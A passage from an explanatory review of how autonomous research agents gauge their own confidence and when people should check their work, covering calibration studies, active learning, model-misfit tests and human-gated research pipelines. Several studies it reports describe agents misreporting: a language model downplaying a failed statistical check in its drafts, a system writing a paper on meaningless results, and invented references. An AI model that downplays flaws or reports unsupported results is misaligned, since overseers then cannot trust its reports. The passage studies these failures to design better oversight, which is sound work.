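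Khosravi and Huo prove that, with high probability, the failure rate stays close to the limit at every point, and the margin shrinks as the model releases more answers. But the method needs the check's result after every answer, and it guarantees nothing about errors the check can't detect. It could work for an agent whose code has to pass tests, but it wouldn't work for a claim about why an enzyme is stable, because no program can check that quickly.

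### Is stated confidence better than counting steps?

Lin and colleagues also tested how well confidence predicts success while an agent is still working. At each step, the agent stated how confident it was in its current action and how likely the whole task was to succeed. The researchers compared the whole-task estimate with the product of the step confidences and with a simple formula that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. They also tried recalibrating the estimate, or correcting it using the results of other runs.

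One of Alibaba's Qwen models answered 300 HotpotQA questions in up to six steps each. Another Qwen model did 512 runs of simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, and one of Meta's Llama models did 416, with up to 50 steps per run. Each cell below gives the calibration error, where lower is better, and then the AUROC.

| Estimate | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
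|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.650 / 0.293 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.028 / 0.588 | 0.008 / 0.549 | under 0.001 / 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.093 / 0.662 |
| Number of steps only | 0.046 / 0.562 | 0.021 / 0.755 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

On the household tasks, the number of steps predicted whether a run would succeed much better than the agent's own estimate did. Successful runs tended to finish early, while failing runs continued towards the step limit. Llama's estimates were worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.293. On HotpotQA, the agent's estimate ranked runs slightly better than the step count but gave less accurate probabilities, and neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

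The agents were also most overconfident late in the task. On HotpotQA, Qwen's estimate was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Over the last ten steps of the household tasks, Qwen's estimates were 42 points too high and Llama's were 83. This pattern doesn't show up in a single calibration score, because early underconfidence can cancel late overconfidence.

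A stronger model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was less well calibrated than Qwen. It answered more of the same HotpotQA questions correctly (71.7% against 65.7%), but its calibration error was 0.248, about twice Qwen's. Its confidence estimates still ranked runs by likely correctness better than the step count, which was no better than guessing on such short tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated, but they asked for confidence after each task ended, which may explain part of the difference.

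Lin and colleagues present these experiments as an illustration of how to measure confidence, and they didn't test semantic entropy, probes, UProp or SAUP. None of the tasks was scientific, and the long ones used only small models. Still, a laboratory that wants to use an agent's confidence to decide when to call a scientist should first check that it predicts errors better than the step count does.

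### Learning from past outcomes

Recalibration corrects an agent's stated confidence using a log of its past claims and their outcomes. If an agent gave 90% confidence to 200 claims and 150 were right, the laboratory can treat the next claim it gives 90% as 75% likely to be right. Isotonic regression, the method Lin and colleagues used, makes such corrections at all confidence levels without reversing the confidence ranking of any two claims.

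Recalibration doesn't take much data. On HotpotQA, recalibrating on 25 runs with known outcomes improved calibration about three-quarters of the time, and using 200 almost always did. But because recalibration preserves the order of the claims, it can't fix a poor ranking. The recalibrated Llama model had almost no calibration error because it gave nearly every run the same 11% chance of success, so its estimates were little help in telling which runs would fail.

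A correction based on all steps together can also miss errors at particular stages. On HotpotQA, such a correction reduced errors in the early steps but left overconfidence in the late ones almost unchanged. A laboratory with enough records could correct early and late steps separately.

In science, the outcomes may arrive late or not at all. The enzyme agent might learn a melting temperature the next day but need a year of experiments to learn whether its explanation was right. Many of the smaller claims in its notes will never be tested. By the time the slow outcomes arrive, the laboratory may have replaced the model, and the old corrections may not suit the new one. Methods that keep adjusting the threshold have the same difficulty, such as the one in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, which uses feedback after each output.

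The agent's questions can bias the log too. If people check only the claims the agent asks about, the log will mostly contain outcomes for claims the agent doubted. A laboratory could avoid this by also checking a random sample of the claims the agent didn't ask about.

### Using doubt to trigger a second look

An agent with low confidence can reconsider before it asks anyone. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), the agent states its confidence in each action and explains its doubts, and both stay in its memory for later steps. If its confidence is below a threshold, it generates three new proposals that have to address those doubts. The software favours the action proposed most often and with the most confidence. If support for that action is still too weak, the agent rereads its whole history and tries again.

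This raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. When the agent reflected without using its stated doubts as a guide, it reached 66.4% and 33.4%, so extra thinking alone doesn't explain the gains. A threshold of about 90% gave the best balance between success and computation.

The agent's final confidence also separated successful runs from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.968 on ALFWorld. Lin and colleagues' results on the same tasks seem to conflict with this, possibly because the two studies used different models and measured confidence at different times. Even the basic agent in this study scored 0.913 when judged by its confidence at the last step, but it scored only 0.667 when judged by its least confident step. A question asked at the last step can no longer save much work.

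Reflection usually raised the agent's confidence, often more in runs that later failed than in runs that succeeded. An agent that reflects first and asks a scientist only if it is still unsure may therefore decide not to ask in the cases where it needs help. Using the agent's confidence from before reflection, and asking when both the doubt and the stakes are high, would reduce this risk. Reflection also can't supply missing facts, so reconsidering the forty readings would not reveal that the technician replaced a sensor.

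### Confident errors

Confident errors are the hardest to catch. If a model has learned something false, it may give the false answer a high probability and state 95% confidence in it. It may also repeat the answer in ten out of ten attempts, in which case semantic entropy would be zero. In Lin and colleagues' household tasks, the average stated confidence in the action at the first error was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama. The agents often undid the damage, but this used up too many of their 50 steps, so only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed.

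Better calibration doesn't remove these errors, since even a perfectly calibrated agent is wrong on roughly one in a hundred of the claims it is 99% confident in. Lin and colleagues also cite a proof that a calibrated language model must invent some facts, at a rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in its training data, and research relies on many such facts.

Using several models can help if they don't all make the same mistake. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), models debate a multiple-choice question and state a probability for each answer. The software averages the probabilities and uses a conformal cut-off to decide which answers to keep. Across eight subjects, when the models agreed on a wrong answer, more than one answer remained 81.9% of the time, so the system would have asked a person. In the other 18.1% of these cases, it would have gone ahead with the wrong answer.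 A simple confidence threshold can catch as many of these errors, but the conformal method also gives the person a list of the remaining answers.

Random checks can show how often the agent is wrong when it is sure. If a technician checks 60 randomly chosen claims that the agent was sure about and finds no mistakes, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such claims are wrong. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take 15 hours. But a random sample will probably miss any particular error, such as a wrong claim about the sensor. Since so much of the enzyme project depends on that claim, somebody should check it even if the agent is certain.

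## Should the agent run another experiment or ask a person?

An agent that doubts a claim can sometimes test it instead of asking a person. The enzyme agent could message the technician about the forty high readings, or it could have the robot remeasure some of those samples. Active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the data it learns from, has methods for comparing how much the agent would learn from each option. But the option that teaches the agent the most may not be the one that best helps it avoid a bad decision.

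### Choosing what to learn next

In uncertainty sampling, the simplest method, a program asks about the cases it is least sure of. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) used it to train programs that recognise news stories on a given topic from the headline. Random examples teach such a program little when the topic is rare. If one story in 1,000 is relevant, a person who labels 500 at random will usually find none. Lewis and Gale's program started with three relevant headlines and estimated the probability that each of about 319,000 others was relevant. It then requested labels for four headlines with probabilities close to 50%, two above and two below, retrained itself and repeated the process until it had about 1,000 labels. A program trained on random headlines needed up to 500 times as many labels to do equally well.

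A program can also train several learners on the same data and ask about the case on which they disagree most, as Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in *Query by committee*. One of their test problems was the high–low game, in which a learner finds a hidden number by asking whether it is above or below other numbers. Suppose one learner guesses 40 and another guesses 60. Asking about 50 will prove one of them wrong, but asking about 90 probably won't. With this method, the error falls exponentially as the number of questions grows. Freund, Shamir and colleagues, in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, proved the same for a committee of two whenever its questions yield at least some minimum amount of information. As Lewis and Gale point out, the theory assumes noise-free data and a perfect rule for the learners to find. Laboratory data have plenty of noise and may not follow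 such a rule.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, had already supplied a way to measure how much an experiment would teach. It compares the uncertainty now with the average uncertainty after the result:

expected information gain = H(now) − average H(after the result)

H is the entropy, as in UProp. Lindley intended the measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

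An agent should choose its questions by the expected loss from a wrong decision, not by uncertainty alone. Suppose the enzyme agent thinks two buffers are equally likely for one old reading, and is 95% sure that it has chosen the right variants to order. Uncertainty sampling would have it ask about the buffer, because it is less sure of that answer. But one wrong label among a thousand will hardly affect the project, while a 5% chance of wasting $6,000 is an expected loss of $300, so the agent should ask about the order. Active learning also leaves open when to stop asking. Lewis and Gale's procedure continues for as long as the teacher is willing to label examples, and a scientist with other work may not be willing for long.

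### An experiment, a repeat or a question

Suppose the agent thinks a faulty sensor and a different buffer are equally likely explanations for the high readings. That is one bit of uncertainty. It could have the robot measure stored samples on a freshly calibrated instrument, a test that identifies the right cause 90% of the time. The agent's uncertainty after the test would be

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

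so the test yields about 0.53 bits. A quick repeat on a noisier instrument, right only 60% of the time, yields about 0.03 bits. The agent would need about 40 of these repeats, with independent errors, for the majority to be right as often as the better test.

Suppose that acting on the wrong explanation would waste 40 hours, the technician's memory is right 80% of the time, and an hour of laboratory time matters as much as an hour of the technician's time.

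| Option | Chance of being right | Expected information | Time taken | Expected loss, including that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 50% | 0 bits | None | 20 hours |
| Quick repeat | 60% | 0.03 bits | 30 minutes | 16.5 hours |
| Better test | 90% | 0.53 bits | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Ask the technician | 80% | 0.28 bits | 15 minutes | 8.25 hours |

The better test yields the most information, but asking has the lowest expected loss. If a mistake would waste more than about 58 hours, the test is the better choice because its extra reliability is worth the six hours.

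The agent could also run the test and ask the technician. The two answers would agree 74% of the time, and the agent would then be 97% sure. When they disagreed, it would be only 69% sure of the test's answer, which might justify more work before it acts. But if it had to act at once, it would follow the test either way, so the technician's answer would not change what it did.

An experiment, like a question, is useless for a decision if its result can't change what the agent does. For example, if the agent is already 90% sure that the sensor is to blame, one quick repeat yields about 0.01 bits of information, but even a result pointing to the buffer would leave the agent 86% sure that the sensor is to blame.

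### When is a repeat worthwhile?

A surprisingly good result may be a lucky error. Repeating the measurement helps rule that out, but it uses a measurement that could have gone to something new. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested how five language models handle this choice in simulated searches for a good protein. In each search, the model could make 60 measurements, with a typical error of about 7%, before nominating one of 160,000 candidates. This table shows the results on an artificial set of candidates, where the best possible value was 8.76.

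| Who chose | Share of measurements spent on repeats | True value of the nominated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| A simple fixed rule | 24% | 7.87 |

The fixed rule tried small changes to its best candidate and repeated one of the four measurements in each round. It beat all five models, whether they repeated measurements too often or too rarely. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually nominated a candidate it had measured only once.

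The right number of repeats depends on how large the noise is compared with the differences between the leading candidates. With data from two real proteins, the fixed rule did best with almost no repeats, because the leading candidates differed by much more than the noise. Repeats began to help only when Karim and Keon made the noise about four times as large for one protein and eight times as large for the other.

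The three models that repeated measurements most often seem to have done so because they couldn't come up with new candidates. On one of the real proteins, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. When a program gave them a list of ten untried candidates, they repeated less and nominated much better proteins. A summary of their past readings barely changed how often they repeated measurements. So an agent that keeps repeating an experiment may need a new idea more than another reading. A scientist could supply one, but here a simple program was enough. The models had no tools and no memory beyond a log of results, so agents with better software might do better.

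Repeating a measurement also can't remove an error that all the readings share. More measurements from Liverpool's saturated detector would have agreed with each other and still been too low.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

The calculations so far assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, an early paper on choosing data by information gain, says this assumption may be the main weakness of such methods.

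Suppose two things went wrong in the enzyme laboratory that week. The sensor was faulty on some days, and the technician used a different buffer on others. The agent assumes a single cause. It tests ten of the forty samples, and seven results point to the sensor and three to the buffer. If the agent treats results as 90% reliable, each one favors its explanation by nine to one. The three buffer results cancel three of the sensor results and leave four, so the agent calculates odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, that the sensor explains everything. It is now 99.98% sure of a wrong answer. Ten more results in the same proportion would raise the odds to 43 million to 1.

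The agent could still notice that its leading explanation fits badly. If the sensor alone were at fault, only about one result in ten should point to the buffer. The chance of three or more in ten would be about 7%, and the chance of six or more in twenty about 1%. So as the data accumulate, the agent becomes more confident in its explanation while the fit gets worse. An agent that only compares its hypotheses with each other will miss this. More of the same tests would only help it choose between two wrong explanations, whereas the technician might remember both events.

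*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) tested agents in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, where scientific intuition could mislead them. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five rules, even in the best of three attempts. Newer models may do better. The scoring ignored false rules, so the results don't show how often the agents accepted a wrong explanation when they hadn't found the right one.

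### CARTOGRAPH: select, resolve or refuse

Shah and Kartik designed CARTOGRAPH, a program that runs alongside a research agent and watches for this problem. It works with a fixed library of mathematical models, such as three models of how the body absorbs and removes a drug taken by mouth. The program selects the next experiment, declares a question resolved, or accepts none of the models in the library.

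To select an experiment, the program estimates how much each one would reduce the uncertainty about the quantities on which the models disagree:

score = tr(Λ) − tr((Λ⁻¹ + G)⁻¹)

Λ describes the current uncertainty about those quantities, G is the information the experiment would add, and tr adds up the variances. If one quantity is unresolved, with a variance of 1, and an experiment would add information of 4, the variance would fall to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the score would be 0.8.

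In a simulated chain of processes with eight rate coefficients, this rule chose the best available experiment in 65% of 144 trials. Choosing the experiment on which the models disagreed most did so in only 2%. But with the three drug models, the two approaches tied in six of seven cases, so choosing by disagreement may be good enough when the library is small.

The program declares a question resolved when the experiments have pinned down every quantity on which the models disagree. This doesn't show that any of the models is right, so after each experiment the program also calculates a residual, a measure of how badly the best model fits:

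ρ = misfit of the best model / size of the main features of the data

If ρ is above a threshold, set at 0.25 for the drug models, the program flags the library as inadequate. If ρ is lower and the best model is clearly ahead of the next best, the program tentatively accepts that model. Otherwise it stays undecided. Because it recalculates ρ after every experiment, it can later withdraw its acceptance.

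Shah and Kartik simulated three drugs that none of the models could represent, including one that the body removes less efficiently at high doses. The program accepted a model for each drug in the first rounds, then withdrew it when ρ rose above the threshold of 0.25. For a fourth drug, which did fit the library, the program kept its model throughout, and the final ρ was 0.13. The final values for the other three were 0.26, 0.33 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.30, the program would have accepted a wrong model for the first of these, and with 0.35, for all three.

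The researchers also tried using the uncertainty in the best model's predictions as a warning. The uncertainty stayed below the threshold for all four drugs, because a model can make precise predictions and still be wrong. An agent that paused only when its predictions were uncertain would have missed all three failures.

Real data may often trigger refusals. For 88 of 96 sets of measurements from a US Environmental Protection Agency database, at least one of the three models failed to fit. Shah and Kartik take this as a sign that the library is too small for many chemicals, although another model in the library might still have fitted some of those sets. When the published algorithm flags the library, it goes on to the next experiment instead of stopping. A laboratory would have to add a step that calls a scientist, who could add a new model, which further experiments can't do.

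### The audit of A-Lab's claims

Shah and Kartik adapted the residual test to A-Lab's 40 claims of success. Their score combined how badly the calculated X-ray curve fitted the measured one, how much of the powder was not the target, and how much of it was the most common unwanted compound. They compared this score with simpler rules that each used only one of these measurements.

| What the rule used | Flags among 4 inconclusive claims | Flags among 36 confirmed claims |
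|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 4 | 4 |
| Fit of the X-ray curve only | 0 | 2 |
| Share of the target compound only | 4 | 4 |

Half of the combined score's eight flags were false alarms. That might be acceptable, since a crystallographer would have had eight claims to check instead of 40. But flagging powders with too little of the target would have worked equally well. Sending the crystallographer only the worst fits would have missed all four inconclusive claims.

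Four cases provide very little evidence that the test is reliable, because a test that catches only half of all doubtful claims would still catch all four one time in 16. Shah and Kartik also set their threshold using some of the confirmed claims that they then audited, so the test might raise more false alarms on new data. When they resampled those claims, they found that the threshold of 0.78 could have been anywhere from about 0.50 to 1.09.

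The audit also leaves out the critics' main objection, about disordered metals. Shah and Kartik counted a claim as inconclusive if the compound's structure or composition was in doubt, but not if the only doubt was whether its metals were ordered. Even a perfect score would not show that the test could catch a disordered compound mistaken for an ordered one.

### Do agents learn from their results?

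Another experiment is useful only if the agent changes its mind in response. Möller and colleagues cite *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) as evidence that language models may not do this. That paper tested agents on a search for genes that affect a cell in a particular way.

In each search, the agent had five rounds and chose 128 genes per round from more than 18,000. One version of the agent received the true results after each round. The other received shuffled results, which Gupta and colleagues had randomly reassigned among the genes. This table gives the average number of relevant genes found across five datasets.

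| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

All three models did slightly better with the shuffled results. Choosing genes at random found an average of 30.3, and Qwen did no better than that with the real results, so it had no advantage to lose when they were shuffled. Claude's result is more informative because Claude did much better than chance. Its advantage apparently came from what it had learned about genes in training, since the experiments made no difference.

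These models are now old, and later studies found that newer ones do use results. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, ran similar searches with records of how switching off genes changes the appearance of cells. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 29.3 relevant genes with true results, 18.4 with shuffled results and 20.4 with no results. The slightly older Sonnet 4.5 found 21.8 with true results and 20.1 with none, which was not a significant difference. One reason may be that 45% of the genes Sonnet 4.5 proposed weren't in the collection available for testing, so the software often replaced them with random ones.

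Two other recent papers also found evidence that language models use the results of earlier experiments. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), every language model tested did worse when it wasn't told which genes had been relevant. However, a program trained specifically to learn from such results did better than the language models. In *Prior or Feedback?* (2026), Chan and Mora Jimenez had a language model choose settings for training neural networks that solve physics equations. When they swapped the scores among the settings it had already tried, its next choice changed in every case.

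None of these studies tested whether an agent's stated confidence depends on the data, but the older result shows why a laboratory shouldn't assume that it does. If an agent makes the same choices with real and shuffled results, its confidence may also come from its training, even if it rises after every experiment. A laboratory could check this without new measurements by giving a copy of the agent shuffled results. If the enzyme agent is 90% sure with either set of results that surface changes add stability, its experiments haven't contributed to that confidence and give it no extra reason to proceed without asking.

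Even if the agent's confidence changes, it may change by the wrong amount. *When Does Feedback Help?* (2026), a study of programs that design electrical measurements on cells, distinguishes whether feedback changes a program's actions from whether it improves the outcome. In one task, the first measurement affected the choice of the second, but this improved predictions of new data only very slightly. A laboratory therefore still has to check the calibration of an agent that passes the shuffling test.

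## At which stages of a project does human input help most?

If an agent's confidence is a poor guide to when it needs help, a laboratory can choose in advance the stages at which a person will look at the work. Stopping at every stage takes the most time, and it didn't produce the best papers in the one experiment that compared several schedules.

### Seven schedules for one system

That experiment used AutoResearchClaw, the 23-stage research system with both fixed gates and SmartPause. Liu and colleagues ran it on ten machine learning topics, from the idea to the finished paper, in seven modes that differed in when the system received expert advice. The researchers had scripted this advice beforehand. Each paper received a score from 1 to 10, and 5 or higher counted as acceptance.

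| Mode | Stages with human input | Valid papers from ten topics | Mean quality | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft, final quality review | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality review | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
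| CoPilot | The six stages of Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Early and late advice fixed different problems. On one topic, early advice cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60, few enough for the system to run, and specified suitable statistical tests. But early advice alone barely raised the mean quality, because a sound experiment can still lead to a paper that claims too much. Late advice kept papers from claiming more than the measurements supported, and it produced some of the strongest individual papers. But four of the ten runs in that mode produced no valid paper, because advice on a draft can't supply missing results.

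One topic shows why both were needed. The system was meant to compare eight versions of cross-validation, a way of testing a model on data held back from its training. In Full-Auto mode, all eight gave identical results, with zero bias and zero variation. The system wrote the paper anyway, and it scored 4. The software for catching invented numbers found nothing wrong because the zeros were real outputs of the experiment. In CoPilot mode, the advice was to check that the methods gave different results, that the slowest one could finish within the time limit, and that the logs supported every claim in the paper. This time the methods gave different results, and the paper scored 8.

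Finding that fault may not have required a person. A checking program had already flagged the eight results as identical, but the run continued. A rule that halted the run at this warning would have alerted someone to the problem before the system started writing.

### How good is the evidence for six stops?

The experiment supports a few well-chosen stops over none. It is weaker evidence that six are better than three or 23.

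Liu and colleagues calculate acceptance as a share of valid papers, which gives 87.5% for CoPilot and 50% for Step-by-Step. As a share of all ten topics, the figures are 70% and 50%, a difference of two papers. Scoring every invalid run as zero would reduce the gap in mean quality to 5.8 against 5.2. However, 11 of the 13 invalid runs across all modes failed at the drafting stage, where the software stops if it has no usable results. Stopping is better than inventing results, so a score of zero would be harsh. On matched topics, CoPilot still led by 2.16 points, so the missing papers don't explain its advantage.

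Step-by-Step's much worse result is harder to explain. It covered all six of CoPilot's stages, and according to Liu and colleagues, each mode received the same advice at the stages it covered. They think Step-by-Step's other 17 stops, which were mostly plain approvals, added noise. The advice was scripted and nobody was reviewing live, so reviewer boredom can't be the reason. Each mode had only one run per topic, so some of the gap may be chance.

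Even the number of interventions is uncertain. The results table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the text gives 19 and 29. The higher figures may include extra pauses or several pieces of advice at one stage, but Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Software also did the grading. In the cross-validation example, the scores of 4 and 8 came from the system's own final quality review, which is one of the stages where CoPilot received advice.

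Running the system again might be an alternative to asking a scientist. In a separate test on the same topics, Liu and colleagues ran the fully autonomous mode three times per topic and kept the highest-scoring paper. The mean score was 5.62, higher than in every mode with human input except CoPilot, although only three of the ten papers reached 5. A run costs $3 to $15 in model time, so two more runs may be cheaper than an hour with an expert. But a laboratory would need a reliable way to tell which of the three papers was best.

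A larger comparison covered 25 topics and scored only the experiments and their analysis. CoPilot's overall score was 0.648, against 0.596 for full autonomy. The score for running the code rose only slightly, from 0.562 to 0.578, while the score for analysing the results rose from 0.442 to 0.523. Human input therefore seems to have helped more with analysing the results than with running the code. The overall gain was much smaller than the gain in paper quality.

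These results don't show whether SmartPause works. Liu and colleagues had no mode in which SmartPause alone decided when to stop. According to an appendix, CoPilot, the best mode, received "smart pauses" on top of its six fixed stops, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed, but they didn't do this with SmartPause. They don't report how often it paused or whether the work had a fault when it did. Its threshold is supposed to adapt to a researcher's approvals, but scripted input is a poor test of that.

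### Three gates in social science

A larger experiment tested gates together with another safeguard. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes HLER, a system for economics and related fields. A language model proposes questions, criticises the study design and interprets the results. Fixed programs prepare the data and run the statistics, so the same input always gives the same output. A person chooses the research question, reviews the design and decides whether to approve the paper for publication.

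Zhu and colleagues compared HLER with a baseline that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but let it write its own code and had no gates. Each version did 100 runs, split evenly among UK Biobank, two modern Chinese surveys and a Qing dynasty population register. Three experts judged every run.

| Problem | Baseline | HLER |
|---|---|---|
| The data could not answer the question | 63% | 17% |
| The design could not support a causal claim | 69% | 35% |
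| The results, text or references were inconsistent | 71% | 22% |
| Critical failure | 72% | 16% |

In the last row, only 16% of HLER's runs count as failures, even though 35% had a design that couldn't support a causal claim. This is because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success at containing the flaw if the person at the final gate refused to approve the flawed paper. HLER must therefore have withheld at least 19 of its 100 papers, the difference between 35 and 16. The baseline had no gate, so it could not withhold any.

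This is a reasonable way to measure how many bad papers get out, but a poor way to measure how much good research a system produces, because a gate that refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many papers the gates withheld, or whether any of them were sound. The number of HLER runs with none of the three problems could be from 26, if no run had more than one problem, to 65, if the problems overlapped as much as possible. The baseline had 28 runs without a critical failure. Its problems overlapped almost completely, and if HLER's did too, about 64 HLER runs had none of the three. So HLER probably produced more good research, but the fall in weak designs from 69% to 35% is a fairer measure of the improvement than the fall in the failure rate from 72% to 16%.

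One withheld paper shows what the final gate can add. The system tested whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation by comparing rural residents with urban ones before and after the scheme began. This method works only if the two groups were following parallel trends beforehand. A fixed program checked this and found that they clearly were not. In its early drafts, the language model played the problem down and tried to repair it by restricting the sample. Later reviews gave the problem more weight, and the person at the gate declined to approve the paper. A pause triggered by uncertainty would have depended on the same model that had played the problem down.

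### Gates or fixed programs?

HLER changed two things at once, so Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 projects on the two modern Chinese surveys to separate the effects of each change. This table shows how many runs had a critical failure.

| | With human gates | Without gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Gates reduced failures from 21 of 40 to 13 of 40 when the rows are pooled, and fixed programs reduced them from 23 of 40 to 11 of 40 when the columns are pooled. The programs seem to have helped more, even though the scoring favoured the gates, which could turn a failure into a success by withholding the paper. A laboratory that can replace some of an agent's improvised code with tested programs should probably do that before adding to a scientist's workload.

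Zhu and colleagues suggest that gates and fixed programs may reinforce each other, because removing both raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone (15 and 25 points). But gates prevented five failures in 20 runs without fixed programs and only three with them, as one would expect if the two prevent some of the same failures. There were too few runs per condition to settle the question, and Zhu and colleagues call their reading exploratory.

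It is also unclear how the programs helped. In the main experiment, the experts named faulty data processing as the main problem in only one run of each version. The biggest reductions were in invented references or facts (from 21 runs to 3) and in text that didn't match the results (from 18 to 3), so fixed programs may make it easier to report results correctly.

The experiment always switched the three gates on or off together, so it can't show which stage mattered most. It also didn't measure how long people spent at each gate. The results do hint that gates help most on unfamiliar data, as Zhu and colleagues expected. The failure rate fell furthest, from 88% to 16%, on the Qing register, the dataset with the fewest mentions in the medical literature. But the pattern rests on that one dataset. Among the other three, the failure rate fell least on the one with the fewest mentions.

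### How much attention does one stage deserve?

Zhu and colleagues also offer a theory of how to divide a person's attention. A researcher has one unit of effort and spends a share λ of it at a gate on one stage and the rest on general oversight of the project. In simplified notation, the best share is

λ = ln(b × g / o) / g

Here b is the burden of sorting through the agent's output at that stage, g is the effectiveness of effort at the gate, and o is the effectiveness of general oversight. If the result is zero or less, the stage should have no gate.

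If g is 2 and o is 1, a stage with a burden of 2 should get 69% of the effort, one with a burden of 1 should get 35%, and one with a burden of 0.5 should get none. In the theory, the burden grows with the number of alternatives the agent generates, so a stage where it proposes thirty hypotheses deserves more attention than one where it runs a single standard test. This is a sensible argument against stopping at every stage, but nobody has measured these quantities in a laboratory, and the formula doesn't account for how much damage a mistake at each stage would do.

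### Does guidance help good runs or rescue bad ones?

*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PaperClaw, a system that a person can interrupt at any stage. A paper written with human guidance scored 7.0 out of 10 overall, and one written without it scored 6.5, although the study's text reports a tie at 7.0. The two papers scored the same for soundness and experimental rigour. The guided paper did better mainly on clarity, at 8.0 against 7.1.

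Another autonomous run stalled after checking whether its experiment was feasible, and its draft had no measured results and scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that guidance mainly helps the weakest runs. This is plausible, but they compared papers on different topics, used a language model to grade them, and don't report that guidance improved the stalled run. If they are right, that is a reason to use triggered pauses, because a program can easily detect that a project has no results and call somebody while the runs that are going well continue.

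### What people were actually asked

Logs from two long projects show which decisions reached a person. In the copper–zinc catalyst project, nine of the 16 interventions were approvals, which Fei and colleagues list.

| Stage | What a person approved |
|---|---|
| Planning | The research proposal and the experiment plan |
| Precision tests | One sampling density for every crystal face, so that results were comparable |
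| Fast screening | Spending the main computing budget on candidates ranked by a fast machine learning model |
| Calibration | Checking the fast model against full quantum calculations, then using it only to order the queue after it got the main trend wrong |
| Main calculations | Keeping results that had levelled off without meeting the strict criterion, and extending the study to zinc-rich alloys |
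| Analysis | Moving computing time from a low-priority calculation to the test of matched formate densities |
| Manuscript | The final claims, after the system had withdrawn one and weakened others |

Each stage of the project had one or two approvals. Most concerned how to use computing time, what standard of evidence to accept, or what to claim. Some mattered a great deal. For example, 29 of the 50 main calculations never met the strict criterion, so the study depended on somebody agreeing they were good enough.

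All nine log entries record a person's approval at these decisions, so the other interventions show more clearly what people added. A person supplied the rule for rejecting calculations in which the surface had rearranged unrealistically, and it removed eight results. People can also introduce errors. In this project, they decided partway through to split the work into two papers, and after the halves were merged again, the manuscript still cited a "companion study" that was only the system's own earlier draft.

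The other project had even less human input. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one agent about ten weeks to improve the design of an image-recognition network. It tested roughly a hundred hypotheses, and the record lists nine human interventions. People wrote the brief, stopped the agent from repeatedly checking whether its jobs had finished, gave it access to the literature, and made it reread its whole log at the start of each session. They also moved it to harder problems, twice pushed it towards bolder ideas, and ended the project. The agent made every decision about hypotheses, code changes and interpretation.

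Safdar and Saadeldin call these interventions strategic, but one came close to choosing the experiments. When they asked for bolder ideas, they gave five examples, and the agent then tried versions of all five.

The intervention that seems to have helped most came after several dozen hypotheses had brought little progress. Results improved again once the agent could search the literature, though the researchers changed other things at the same time. Before then, no single experiment had given the agent a reason to ask for help. As instructed, it tested a change, kept it if the score rose and discarded it otherwise. This rule favoured small, safe changes. An agent that paused only when it doubted a single step would probably have missed the problem, but one told to call somebody after, say, 15 experiments without improvement would have caught it.

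### What scientists want to keep

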